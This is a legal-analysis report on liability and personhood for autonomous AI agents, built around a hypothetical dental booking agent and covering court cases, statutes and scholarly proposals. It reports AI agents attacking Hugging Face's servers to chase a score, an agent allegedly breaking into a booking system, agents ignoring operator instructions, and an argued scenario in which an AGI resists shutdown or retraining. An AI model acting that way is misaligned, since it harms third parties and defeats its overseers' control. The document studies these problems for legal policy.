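In its discussion paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, the Law Commission doubts that any current system is advanced enough to warrant legal personality. The paper makes no proposals for reform, according to the accompanying announcement.

### Ships and ownerless agents

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that societies confer personhood to solve practical problems, rather than discovering whether an AI system "really" is a person. Societies can grant some of the rights and responsibilities of personhood without the others, so an agent could be subject to sanctions but unable to vote. The paper rejects consciousness as the test, objecting that people treat the possibility of consciousness as enough to start a debate about an AI system's rights, but demand an impossible standard of proof before giving it responsibilities.

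The main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, it keeps running, and years later it harms someone. A rule that every agent must have a human sponsor would not help the victim, because the sponsor is dead. Other sponsors may be hiding behind shell companies.

Leibo and colleagues find a precedent in maritime law. A ship's owner may be abroad or impossible to identify, so a claimant can have the ship itself arrested, and a court can sell it to pay the judgment. Similarly, an agent could register, and a court could seize its money or cancel its registration. The companies that run the underlying language models would refuse to serve an unregistered agent.

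One proposal for agents that have owners draws on Roman law. A slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to trade with, and was liable only up to the fund's value. A "digital peculium" would be capital or insurance that an agent must have before it may do business.

Copying is a serious problem for any such scheme. An agent under sanction could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company may start a "phoenix company" to escape its debts. Leibo and colleagues describe two broad remedies. Each agent could have a persistent identity backed by money that it forfeits for bad behaviour. Or an agent could be allowed to operate only within a network of supervisors and peers, who would share the penalty if they failed to restrain it.

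Comparing AI agents to ships, which courts can arrest, is of limited help. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, point out that a lawsuit against a thing is about the legal relations between humans and that thing. Arresting a ship works because the ship is valuable and somebody wants it back, but a copy of an agent may be worth nothing. If the agent has money, a law could let courts freeze its account without recognizing the agent as a legal person.

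Ownerless agents are still the strongest argument for personhood, since there may be no one else to sue. A legislature could instead require someone to shut them down. Leibo and colleagues worry that an agent may by then have become essential to a payment system or a supply chain, but that risk is at least as good a reason to keep agents without a responsible owner out of such roles as it is to grant them personhood.

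### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a very different case for AI personhood in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that are at least as capable as humans and can pursue long-term goals of their own. They would give such systems rights to keep humans safe, whether or not the systems are conscious.

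Under current law the system would be somebody's property. If its goals differed from its owner's, the owner would want to shut it down or retrain it, and it would have a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Threatening the system with punishment would add little, because it would already expect to be turned off. A right not to be turned off wouldn't solve the problem either, since humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable.

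They would therefore give these systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue when they are wronged. An AI system might, for example, exchange a cancer cure for computing power. To show why humans and AI systems might both prefer a deal, they imagine a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect half of the remaining 80%, or 40% of the original total. Any split that gives both sides more than 40% is better than fighting, and trade then increases the total.

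Once an AI system has property and future deals to protect, a court can threaten to take them away. It can also impose a small penalty for a small offence, which it could not do if the only penalty were shutdown. Salib and Goldstein suggest that an AI system's duties could include not improving its own capabilities without human oversight and not buying weapons or political influence. A breach of these duties might do no immediate harm, so the penalty would depend on how far the breach helped the system escape control.

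They acknowledge that the plan could fail. Even if AI systems had these rights, attacking would still be rational for a side that expects the other to attack. A powerful enough system would have nothing to gain from trade, and a moderately powerful one might use its rights to become that powerful. They would still rather grant the rights too early than too late, because they think weak systems would remain easy to control.

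Their argument depends on an AI system that lasts long enough to care about future deals and wants things a court can take. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this description badly. They spent a few days pursuing a score, and a fine would have mattered to them only if it had lowered that score. Owning property might even have made some agents in 2026 more dangerous. Claude Mythos 5, for example, had no money for a phone number when it tried to upload its malicious package.

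### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving AI agents legal duties but no rights. They call such an agent a "legal actor", meaning that its actions count in law as its own and can breach its duties. The law already recognises beings with rights but few duties, such as small children. Slavery is an ugly precedent for imposing duties without rights, which O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge but explicitly reject as a model.

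Their case rests on AI systems now being able to read laws and adjust what they do. We blame the stabber and not the knife, but they think that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. One objection is that many legal duties depend on intent, which a machine may lack. They reply that intending something may largely consist in being disposed to act in ways that bring it about. An agent could have that disposition whether or not it is conscious.

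The people behind the agent would remain accountable. A law might require developers to take reasonable care that their agents obey the law, or make a company strictly liable for deploying one that does not. For high-stakes government work, O'Keefe and colleagues want agents tested before deployment, because legal immunities often prevent people from suing officials or the state afterwards. The agent's duty to obey the law would give courts a standard for judging what humans have built. That standard would be useful because, as *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes, agents will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status.

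Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI system without rights has nothing to lose and so cannot be deterred. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid this problem if their plan works, because a law-following agent would obey because of its training, not out of fear. Their plan depends on designers being able to train an agent to obey reliably. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that trained systems are not code in the usual sense, and that nobody can reduce their behaviour to fixed rules. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that such systems might follow the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. It adds that laws written for humans may not cover acts that are harmless at human speed and scale but harmful when many agents perform them.

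The Hugging Face attack is another reason for caution. By February 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models included an instruction to comply with applicable laws. That instruction did not prevent the attack, although most of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. The proposal is also at an early stage. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not attempt to state a consensus.

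### A defendant with no money

Suppose the law made the dental agent a legal person and the sole defendant for whatever it did on its own initiative. The technology company gives it a bank account containing £500. Mrs Lund wins £20,000 in court and collects £500. The company keeps its profits from selling the agent, registers another one and puts £500 in that account as well. This is the main objection to legal personhood for AI, and it applies to any version in which the agent's liability replaces that of the people behind it. (Whether a company can already escape liability by blaming its AI is a separate question.)

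One reply is to make insurance or a minimum amount of capital compulsory. This would protect Mrs Lund as long as the cover was large enough, and an insurer might charge more for an agent with a bad record. But if a digital peculium capped the owner's liability, as the Roman one did, the victim would bear any loss above the cap. The law can also require insurance without making the agent a legal person, as it does for cars.

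The other reply is to keep humans liable as well. O'Keefe and colleagues insist that giving duties to agents should not deflect responsibility from developers and users, and Leibo and colleagues would also pursue the human operator when one can be found. This answers the objection, but it means that personhood for the agent adds little. If Mrs Lund can recover everything from the practice or the company, she gains nothing from being able to sue the agent too. Suing the agent would help her only if no human could be found or made to pay, and if the agent had money or insurance.

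### Punishing software

Leibo and colleagues give four purposes for sanctions against an AI system, and software differs from people on all four: deterring others, satisfying the human desire for retribution, removing a faulty system and reforming it.

Deterrence works only on an agent that can learn of the penalty and has something to lose. A designer could train agents to avoid whatever leads to penalties, but training them to avoid the harmful acts themselves would be simpler. A financial penalty on the designer can deter without such training, because companies already respond to costs.

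Retribution is even harder. Sparrow argued that punishment requires suffering. If he is right, deleting a system that feels nothing does not punish it, though people may still want it deleted. If AI systems can suffer, punishing them becomes possible, but somebody would have to justify harming them.

Removal is simpler, provided somebody controls every copy. A company can stop running a model on its own servers. But if it has published the model for anyone to download, a court order against one copy leaves the rest running.

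Reform is the most promising of the four, though for software it looks more like repair than punishment. A designer can retrain a model directly, without having to persuade or frighten it into changing like a human offender. A court could order this without finding the model to blame or treating it as a person. But retraining can fail in ways that are hard to see, because one good run proves little, as Anthropic's replays showed. The court would have to test the retrained model many times before letting anyone use it again.

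It's also unclear whom a court would punish. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one model. Retraining or deleting a model would affect any copies that refused to join an attack as much as the ones that carried it out.

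## Can a company defend itself by saying the AI acted alone?

Companies that have tried this defence have mostly lost. A Canadian tribunal and a German higher regional court have rejected versions of it, and California has banned it by statute. When the defence fails, the agent's act counts as the company's own, but the company may still win the case. In a negligence case, the victim still has to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm.

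### How the defence works

Suppose the dental agent cancels Mrs Lund's appointment although the practice has told it never to do so without asking. She sues the practice for negligence, and the practice argues as follows:

1. A defendant is liable in negligence only for harm that its own carelessness caused.
2. If someone else then makes a free and informed decision to do the harmful thing, that decision can break the chain of causation.
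3. The agent decided to cancel, and nobody at the practice told it to.
4. So the agent's decision caused the harm, and the practice's carelessness did not.

The second step is ordinary law, but someone else's later decision is a poor excuse for a person whose job was to guard against it. In 1970 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the case of seven boys from a youth detention centre who slipped away at night from an island camp, took a yacht and damaged another. Their supervisors had allegedly gone to bed. The Home Office, which employed the supervisors, said it could not be liable for what the boys had chosen to do. The judges disagreed, because damage to nearby boats was what anyone would expect from an escape.

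The third step is weaker still, because the agent is not "someone else" in law. Its decision is more like an equipment failure than the act of a stranger. A sufficiently extraordinary event can also break the chain of causation, so the practice would do better to drop the claim that the agent acted independently and argue instead that nobody could have foreseen what it did, which is a separate and much more credible defence.

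### Employees and tools

Mrs Lund also cannot bring what would otherwise be her easiest claim, because vicarious liability requires a person who committed the wrong, and the AI agent is not a legal person. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, likewise requires the agent to be a person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in ways nobody anticipated.

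A company would gain little if the law treated its agent as a person, because employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employee made the decision. The defence that the AI acted alone would succeed only if the law treated the agent as a person whose decisions break the chain of causation, but not as one working for the company.

Some writers would apply these rules to AI by analogy. In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), the legal scholar Anat Lior proposed treating the AI system as an agent and the human or company behind it as its principal, with the principal strictly liable for harm the agent causes. The security expert Bruce Schneier reaches a similar position in *AI and Liability* (2026) by considering companies' incentives. He points out that a company is liable for errors by writers it employs and bound by contracts its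 human representatives sign. If using AI removed that liability, companies would have a reason to replace people with machines even where the machines did worse work.

The incentive argument is strong, but the analogy with employment leaves two questions open. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee did something wrong, and it isn't obvious what counts as carelessness in software. Employers also escape liability when an employee acts for purposes unrelated to the job, so a company might say that its agent had done the same. Having prohibited the act would not be enough to support that defence. In an English case of 1862, a bus company had forbidden its drivers to obstruct rival buses, but it still had to pay when one did, because he was doing his job badly rather than doing something else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a score that OpenAI had set for them,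 which looks more like the bus driver's case than like an employee acting for his own purposes.

### Contracts that software makes

Contract law has had rules for programs that act on their own since the 1990s. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that initiates an action or responds to messages without human review. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if no individual knew about it. The act's official comment anticipated programs that would learn from experience and change their own instructions, and left courts free to read the definition to include them.

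If the dental agent orders 400 boxes of gloves from a supplier's website, the practice can't escape the contract just because no human saw the order. It may have other defenses, such as mistake, which Quoine argued unsuccessfully in Singapore. A 2000 federal law also requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the party it is supposed to bind, so the practice could dispute the contract if, for example, a hacker had taken over the agent.

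These rules protect people who do business with a company's software. They do not help Mrs Lund, who is complaining about an injury, but they show that legislators have long been willing to treat a business as bound by what its software did unsupervised.

### Air Canada and the cosmetic doctors

The best-known case on this defence is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could book at full price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But Air Canada did not give the reduction after travel, as another page of its website stated. The airline refused to refund the difference and said it could not be liable for what the chatbot had told him.

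Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Taken literally, that argument would also have excused it from liability for what its human staff said. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said the argument amounted to claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", a phrase that people, including Schneier, often attribute to the airline itself. Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or a fixed page.

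Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which also required Rivers to decide whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He found that it had not. This was an easy finding because the airline provided no information about what kind of chatbot it was. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

Aesthetify, a company that sells cosmetic treatments, made the defence much more fully before the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, which ruled on 12 May 2026. In April 2025 the chatbot on Aesthetify's website had falsely stated that the company's managing directors, who are doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When a consumer association sued, Aesthetify replied that the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities, so its answers did not reflect any human's intention. It also said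 that a contractor had built the chatbot using only accurate material from the company.

The court was willing to assume that the chatbot was autonomous, but held that this made no difference. Aesthetify had decided to use the chatbot and had set the limits within which it answered. After the complaint, the company easily stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a filter for the word "specialist", which the court took as proof that it had been in control all along. The court regarded the chatbot as a technical means of communicating with patients, not a third party. It also held that Aesthetify could not defend itself by saying the false answers were unforeseeable, because the company itself had broken the rules on misleading advertising. It added that patients were sure to ask whether the doctors were specialists, so the company should have checked.

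The law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for what their website chatbots say. This fits the Hamm judgment better than *Moffatt*, where the tribunal found a lack of care. The Hamm court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims and to pay €260 in warning costs, rather than to compensate an injured patient, and it allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

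Both cases were about false statements, but agents do more than talk. The reasoning in *Moffatt*, that a chatbot is part of the website, does not extend easily to an agent that breaks into another company's servers. The Hamm court's reasoning about control extends further. The standard instructions and software that OpenAI left out of its July test look a lot like Aesthetify's filter.

### Google's AI summaries

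Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two related publishing companies. When someone searched for the publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box suggested, an AI-generated summary above the results began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It linked the publishers to unrelated firms. None of the web pages it cited made that link, and the first did not mention the publishers at all.

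Google argued that its AI summary displayed information from other people's websites, as ordinary search results do, and that users could check the links. This is not quite the same as arguing that the AI had acted alone. German courts generally hold a search engine liable for other people's content only after it has been told of an obvious violation. The Munich court held that the summary was Google's own statement, because it was in new words and contained claims found in none of the sources. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court was also concerned that victims could not sue the websites for claims the websites had never published.

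Google had some success disputing particular claims. The court refused to ban two of them, one because the publishers had not shown it to be false and the other because neither summary contained it. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court also gave the summary less weight as free speech because an algorithm had produced it and it expressed nobody's conviction. So the court treated the statement as Google's when deciding liability, but as only partly Google's when the company wanted it protected as an opinion. Those positions can be reconciled, since people can be liable for publishing things they don't believe, but the machine's independence weakened Google's free speech argument without reducing its liability.

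Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging and concludes that any company which puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what the system generates. German law is probably heading that way, but it is too early to treat the point as settled. The Munich judgment, dated 28 May, is a preliminary injunction from a court of first instance, and Security Management reports that Google will appeal. Such an injunction also doesn't require fault under German law, so the judgment does not decide whether Google would owe damages.

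### The Federal Trade Commission

In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, warned AI companies against the same excuse. Bolt (2026) reported in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* that Ferguson considers the humans who operate a "rogue" AI accountable for it, not the tool. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) describes this as a refusal to treat AI agents as independent actors.

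Two years earlier, Ferguson had dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, he argued that punishing a developer because other people could misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the agency's powers. This is consistent with his later position, because a customer who posts fake reviews can be held responsible for that choice, but when an agent goes wrong, only the company can be held responsible.

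Ferguson's remarks indicate whom the FTC may pursue, but they do not bind a court hearing a private claim like Mrs Lund's. In October the agency was planning to seek information and testimony from executives at leading AI developers. Zweifel-Keegan cautions that criminal hacking laws may not reach as far as consumer-protection law does.

### What California's law bars

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars the defence. If a plaintiff alleges that AI caused a harm, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not assert that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

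The list of defendants covers everyone from the designer to the user, including firms that adapt somebody else's model. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines AI just as broadly, as any machine-based system, at whatever level of autonomy, that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. That includes agents, chatbots and the software that selects posts on social media. The law applies to civil claims, not to prosecutions.

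The following subsection, which FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* reproduces, preserves a good deal. A defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and may offer evidence that another "person or entity" was at fault. (A defendant might be tempted to call the AI itself an "entity" and blame it that way. A court would be unlikely to allow this, since it would bring back the defence that the law had just removed.)

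These exceptions were not in the early draft that legislators considered in spring 2025. The trade group TechNet complained that the draft would remove arguments about foreseeability and user error, and so risked imposing strict liability. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in their analysis of the draft, *AB 316* (2025), that the bill did not change the basis of liability. They said it only removed a "theoretical defense" that nobody seemed to have used in California and that would probably fail anyway. But the analysis also quotes another committee's view that the bill sought to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. The California Legislature amended the bill on 2 September to clarify which defences and evidence remained, and the final text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability.

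TechNet therefore got much of what it wanted. A company may not argue that it isn't liable because the agent made the decision, but it can apparently still argue that it tested the agent for months and that no reasonable company would have expected what happened. Courts will have to separate these two defenses, which are close because the agent's autonomy may be the very reason nobody expected the outcome. As of mid-June 2026, DLA Piper did not know of any American decision comparable to *Moffatt* or the Hamm case.

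Another trade group, Chamber of Progress, objected that the bill barred a defense before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue. That description is fair, because AB 316 gives victims no new claim. But a narrow law is enough for its sponsors' purpose, which was to spare victims years of litigation over whether a company can blame its own AI.

### Losing the defence and winning the case

Suppose Mrs Lund's dentist is in California. The agent cancels her Friday appointment against the practice's instructions, and she sues the practice for negligence, asking for $60,000 for her weekend in hospital.

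The practice's lawyer first argues that the agent acted on its own. The judge rejects this defense under AB 316, and the court treats the cancellation as the practice's act for the rest of the trial. The lawyer can probably still cite the instruction as evidence that the practice took care, but not as proof that the agent alone was to blame.

The lawyer then calls a surgeon, who testifies that the infection had already spread to Mrs Lund's jaw by Thursday morning, so she would have spent the weekend in hospital even if a dentist had seen her on Friday. If the jury believes the surgeon, it will find that the cancellation did not cause the hospital stay and that the practice owes her nothing for it, without having to decide how independent the agent was.

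PPC Land reports that in September 2025 a court in Frankfurt, Germany, accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a false AI summary, but dismissed the claim because the summary was not false.

If the surgeon's evidence fails, the practice has two arguments left. It can try to show that the technology company knew from tests that the agent sometimes ignored such instructions, and that the company told nobody. In that case, the jury may put much of the fault on the company. Or the practice can argue that it did everything a careful dental practice would do and had no reason to expect the cancellation. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence law is adequate if even reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that an agent will harm someone.

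## How is the cost divided between designer, operator and user?

The designer, the operator and the user may each have to pay for their part in the harm an agent causes, and the victim bears the rest. In England, most of the cost will probably fall on the operator or the firm that adapted the model for a particular use. In the European Union, victims will be able to make designers pay without proving carelessness if the product was defective and reached the market after 8 December 2026. In the United States, juries can divide the blame case by case, and members of Congress are debating bills that would shift more of the cost to designers.

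### What the victim has to prove

Mrs Lund has three main routes to compensation.

| Route | What she must prove | Why autonomy makes this hard |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a foreseeable loss | Nobody may have expected what the agent did, or know which precaution would have stopped it |
| Product liability | The agent was defective, and the defect caused her injury | An agent that usually works well has no broken part to point to |
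| Strict liability | The agent caused her injury | She may not know that an agent had anything to do with it |

Lawyers often call product liability strict because a careful manufacturer can still lose. But the victim has to prove a defect, and American courts often ask whether the manufacturer could have used a safer design, which is close to asking whether it was careless. Fully strict liability applies to a few dangerous activities, such as blasting.

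Negligence is hard to judge when the agent chose how to do the job. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, an Australian asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it allegedly broke into the booking system and removed someone to make room. The user could say he expected it to join a waiting list, and the designer could reply that he should have told it to. Interface asks whether the law should expect more care from the user in writing the instruction or from the designer in training the agent to handle an unclear one.

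Mrs Lund also has to prove causation by showing that some precaution would have kept her appointment on the calendar. This is hard because an agent may behave differently each time it runs. One solution is to run it many times. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce suggests simulations that compare different safeguards, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. A court could use evidence like Anthropic's reruns of its models' attacks, but Anthropic had access to the model and the transcripts, which Mrs Lund does not have.

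Courts can sometimes infer fault without such evidence. The legal scholar Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably find fault from that fact alone. That inference is possible because it is clear what a car should do at a red light, but it is less clear what an agent should do when a receptionist asks it to fit another patient into a full calendar.

### The UK statement

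The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) concluded in its final statement, published on 7 July 2026, that England does not need a new liability regime for AI, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind the courts, but a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs the taskforce, and lawyers expect judges to take notice of it.

It expects contracts to settle most disputes between the companies in a supply chain. Mrs Lund has no contract with the technology company, so she would have to sue it for negligence, and her chances would depend partly on how general the company's product is. The designer of a narrow tool, such as software that reads medical scans, may owe patients a duty of care if it should have known that radiologists would struggle to spot the software's errors. The designer of a general-purpose model probably owes no such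 duty for an unforeseeable use. A radiologist owes the patient the same duty with or without the software, and is likely to breach it by failing to supervise the software's output.

A&O Shearman calls firms that build applications on other companies' models the "squeezed middle", because they may be liable to customers for losses they cannot recover from the model's designer. The taskforce's approach follows the law on foreseeability, but it gives the most protection to designers whose models can do the most things, and those designers also know more than anyone else about how their models fail.

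Some operators have to pay even when they were careful. The taskforce gives the example of a public hospital that has taken every reasonable step but uses a supplier's faulty diagnostic tool. The hospital cannot pass on its duty to keep patients safe, so it may have to compensate the patient and then seek a contribution from the supplier. In *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), the English Court of Appeal held that the owner of a dental practice owed a patient such a duty for treatment by self-employed dentists. It is uncertain whether the duty would extend to the appointment calendar, but it may be Mrs Lund's best argument against a practice that took reasonable care.

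Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The taskforce also acknowledged that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops. These statements are compatible, but the exception for unforeseeable acts could become very large, because a more capable agent can act in more ways that nobody has thought of. A court would also have to decide how broadly to describe the "kind" of act.

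Mrs Lund cannot rely on product liability in England. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but the taskforce thinks it generally covers AI only inside a physical product. On that reading, a patient could use the Act if injured by an AI-controlled drill but not by a software calendar. If nobody was at fault, the taskforce wrote, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", so Mrs Lund would bear the loss. The Law Commission is reviewing whether the Act should cover software on its own.

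### The EU's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly counts software as a product. The old rules still govern products that reached the market before the new ones applied. Under the new rules, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release.

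Suppose Mrs Lund lives in Copenhagen and the company released the agent in January 2027. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if she shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

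The company cannot reduce what it owes her by blaming the practice's settings, or exclude its liability by contract. If several companies are liable, she can claim the full amount from any of them, leaving them to divide the cost among themselves. Only her own fault, such as ignoring a message about the cancellation, could reduce her award.

The company's best defence would be that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while it controlled the product. The company's own ignorance would not be enough. It might try this defence if its agent had invented a child in pain to free an appointment, though people have known for years that language models make things up. The directive also allows member states to exclude the defence in some circumstances.

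Many victims of AI agents cannot claim compensation under the directive. It allows people, but not companies, to claim for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. PocketOS could not have used it to recover the cost of its deleted database, and Hugging Face could not have used it to recover the cost of the attack on its servers. The dental practice would not normally be liable under the directive, because it did not make or substantially modify the agent.

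A claim against the practice therefore depends on Danish law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation in some cases. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and formally withdrew it that October. Victims in the EU will therefore often have an easier case against the designer, even if the operator made the worse mistake.

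### The price of a precaution

A company accused of negligence will usually reply that it did enough to prevent the harm. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test of what counts as enough in 1947, in a case about whether a barge's owner should have kept somebody on board. Under his test, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L (B < P × L). Courts rarely put real figures into the formula, but it explains much about what the threat of a lawsuit can achieve.

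Suppose the technology company's agent manages the patient records of several thousand clinics. Each year there is a 1% chance that it will wipe them, which would cost patients and clinics £100 million, so the expected loss is £1 million a year. A monitoring system that costs £300,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.2% and the expected loss to £200,000. Because the system would prevent £800,000 of expected harm a year, more than it costs, the company is negligent if it does not buy it.

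If the company buys the monitor and the agent wipes the records anyway, the company has taken reasonable care and owes nothing. Patients and clinics bear the remaining £200,000 a year of expected harm. Under strict liability, the company would bear it instead, which would give it a reason to look for safer training methods that no court would have known to require, and to withdraw the agent if the harm cost more than the agent earned.

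### A company with too little to lose

Now suppose the company has only £20 million. If the agent wipes the records, the company pays £20 million and goes bankrupt, and the victims lose the other £80 million. Under a negligence rule, the monitor saves the company an expected £200,000 a year, which is 1% of £20 million. Since the monitor costs £300,000, the company does better by going without it, even though a court would certainly find it negligent.

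Making the company strictly liable does not solve this. The company would then also have to pay for accidents that happened despite the monitor, so buying the monitor would save it only £160,000. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this weakness in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem". The dental agent with £500 in its bank account posed the same problem, except that here the defendant is a real company with staff.

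Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive. If the law makes the company strictly liable and requires £100 million of cover, a premium equal to the expected cost would be £1 million a year without the monitor and £200,000 with it, so the monitor would save the company £800,000 a year. But this works only if the insurer can check that the monitor is running and estimate how much it helps. Insurers have decades of claims data for cars and very little for AI agents, and a single flaw in a popular model could cause thousands of losses in the same week.

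Governments could also set up schemes to compensate victims. The EU directive allows, but does not require, member states to do this for people injured by the products of insolvent companies, preferably without public money. Such a scheme helps victims but gives the company no reason to buy the monitor, unless companies pay into the scheme according to the risks they take.

### Weil's damages for near misses

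Some disasters would be too large for any insurer to cover. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed making companies pay for such risks in advance. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe. In one of his examples, an AI system cannot recruit enough volunteers for a drug trial honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. These participants can sue over their injuries, but the same failure in a more powerful system might cause a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to sue.

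Suppose a company is deciding whether to release an agent with a flaw that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster costing £1 trillion. The expected loss is £10 million, and no court could collect any of it after the disaster. The same flaw also has a 10% chance of causing a small accident first. If a court would add £100 million to the damages for that accident, the company would face an additional expected bill of £10 million for releasing the agent.

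American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something similar. Weil would drop that requirement for these cases, make companies strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. The attack on Hugging Face is a good candidate for his proposal, because the same agents could have done far more damage inside a hospital's network.

The weak point in Weil's proposal is the probability of 1 in 100,000, because a jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and expert witnesses might disagree by a factor of a thousand. Constitutional law is another obstacle, because the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be lawful. If the small accident cost £2 million, Weil's award would be fifty times that.

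### Benavides v Tesla

Juries often have to divide fault between a person and a machine's maker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. The car had Autopilot, which helps with steering and speed but requires the driver to pay attention. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

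The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and so led the driver, McGee, to take his eyes off the road, according to Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025). Tesla said McGee was entirely to blame. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's third of that came to $42.6 million, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which the split did not reduce. Punitive damages therefore made up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owed. McGee's share would have been about $86 million, which very few drivers could pay, but he had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. The plaintiffs carried the risk that McGee had no money, whereas Tesla would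 have carried it if it had been liable for the whole loss, as a manufacturer would be under the EU directive.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cap would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

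An operator who approves an agent's actions without reading them is in much the same position as McGee. McGee had the last chance to prevent the crash, but the jury still found Tesla partly responsible. If other juries reason this way, a designer who advertises an agent as able to work unattended will struggle to put the whole loss on a customer who believed the advertisement.

### Cars that drive themselves

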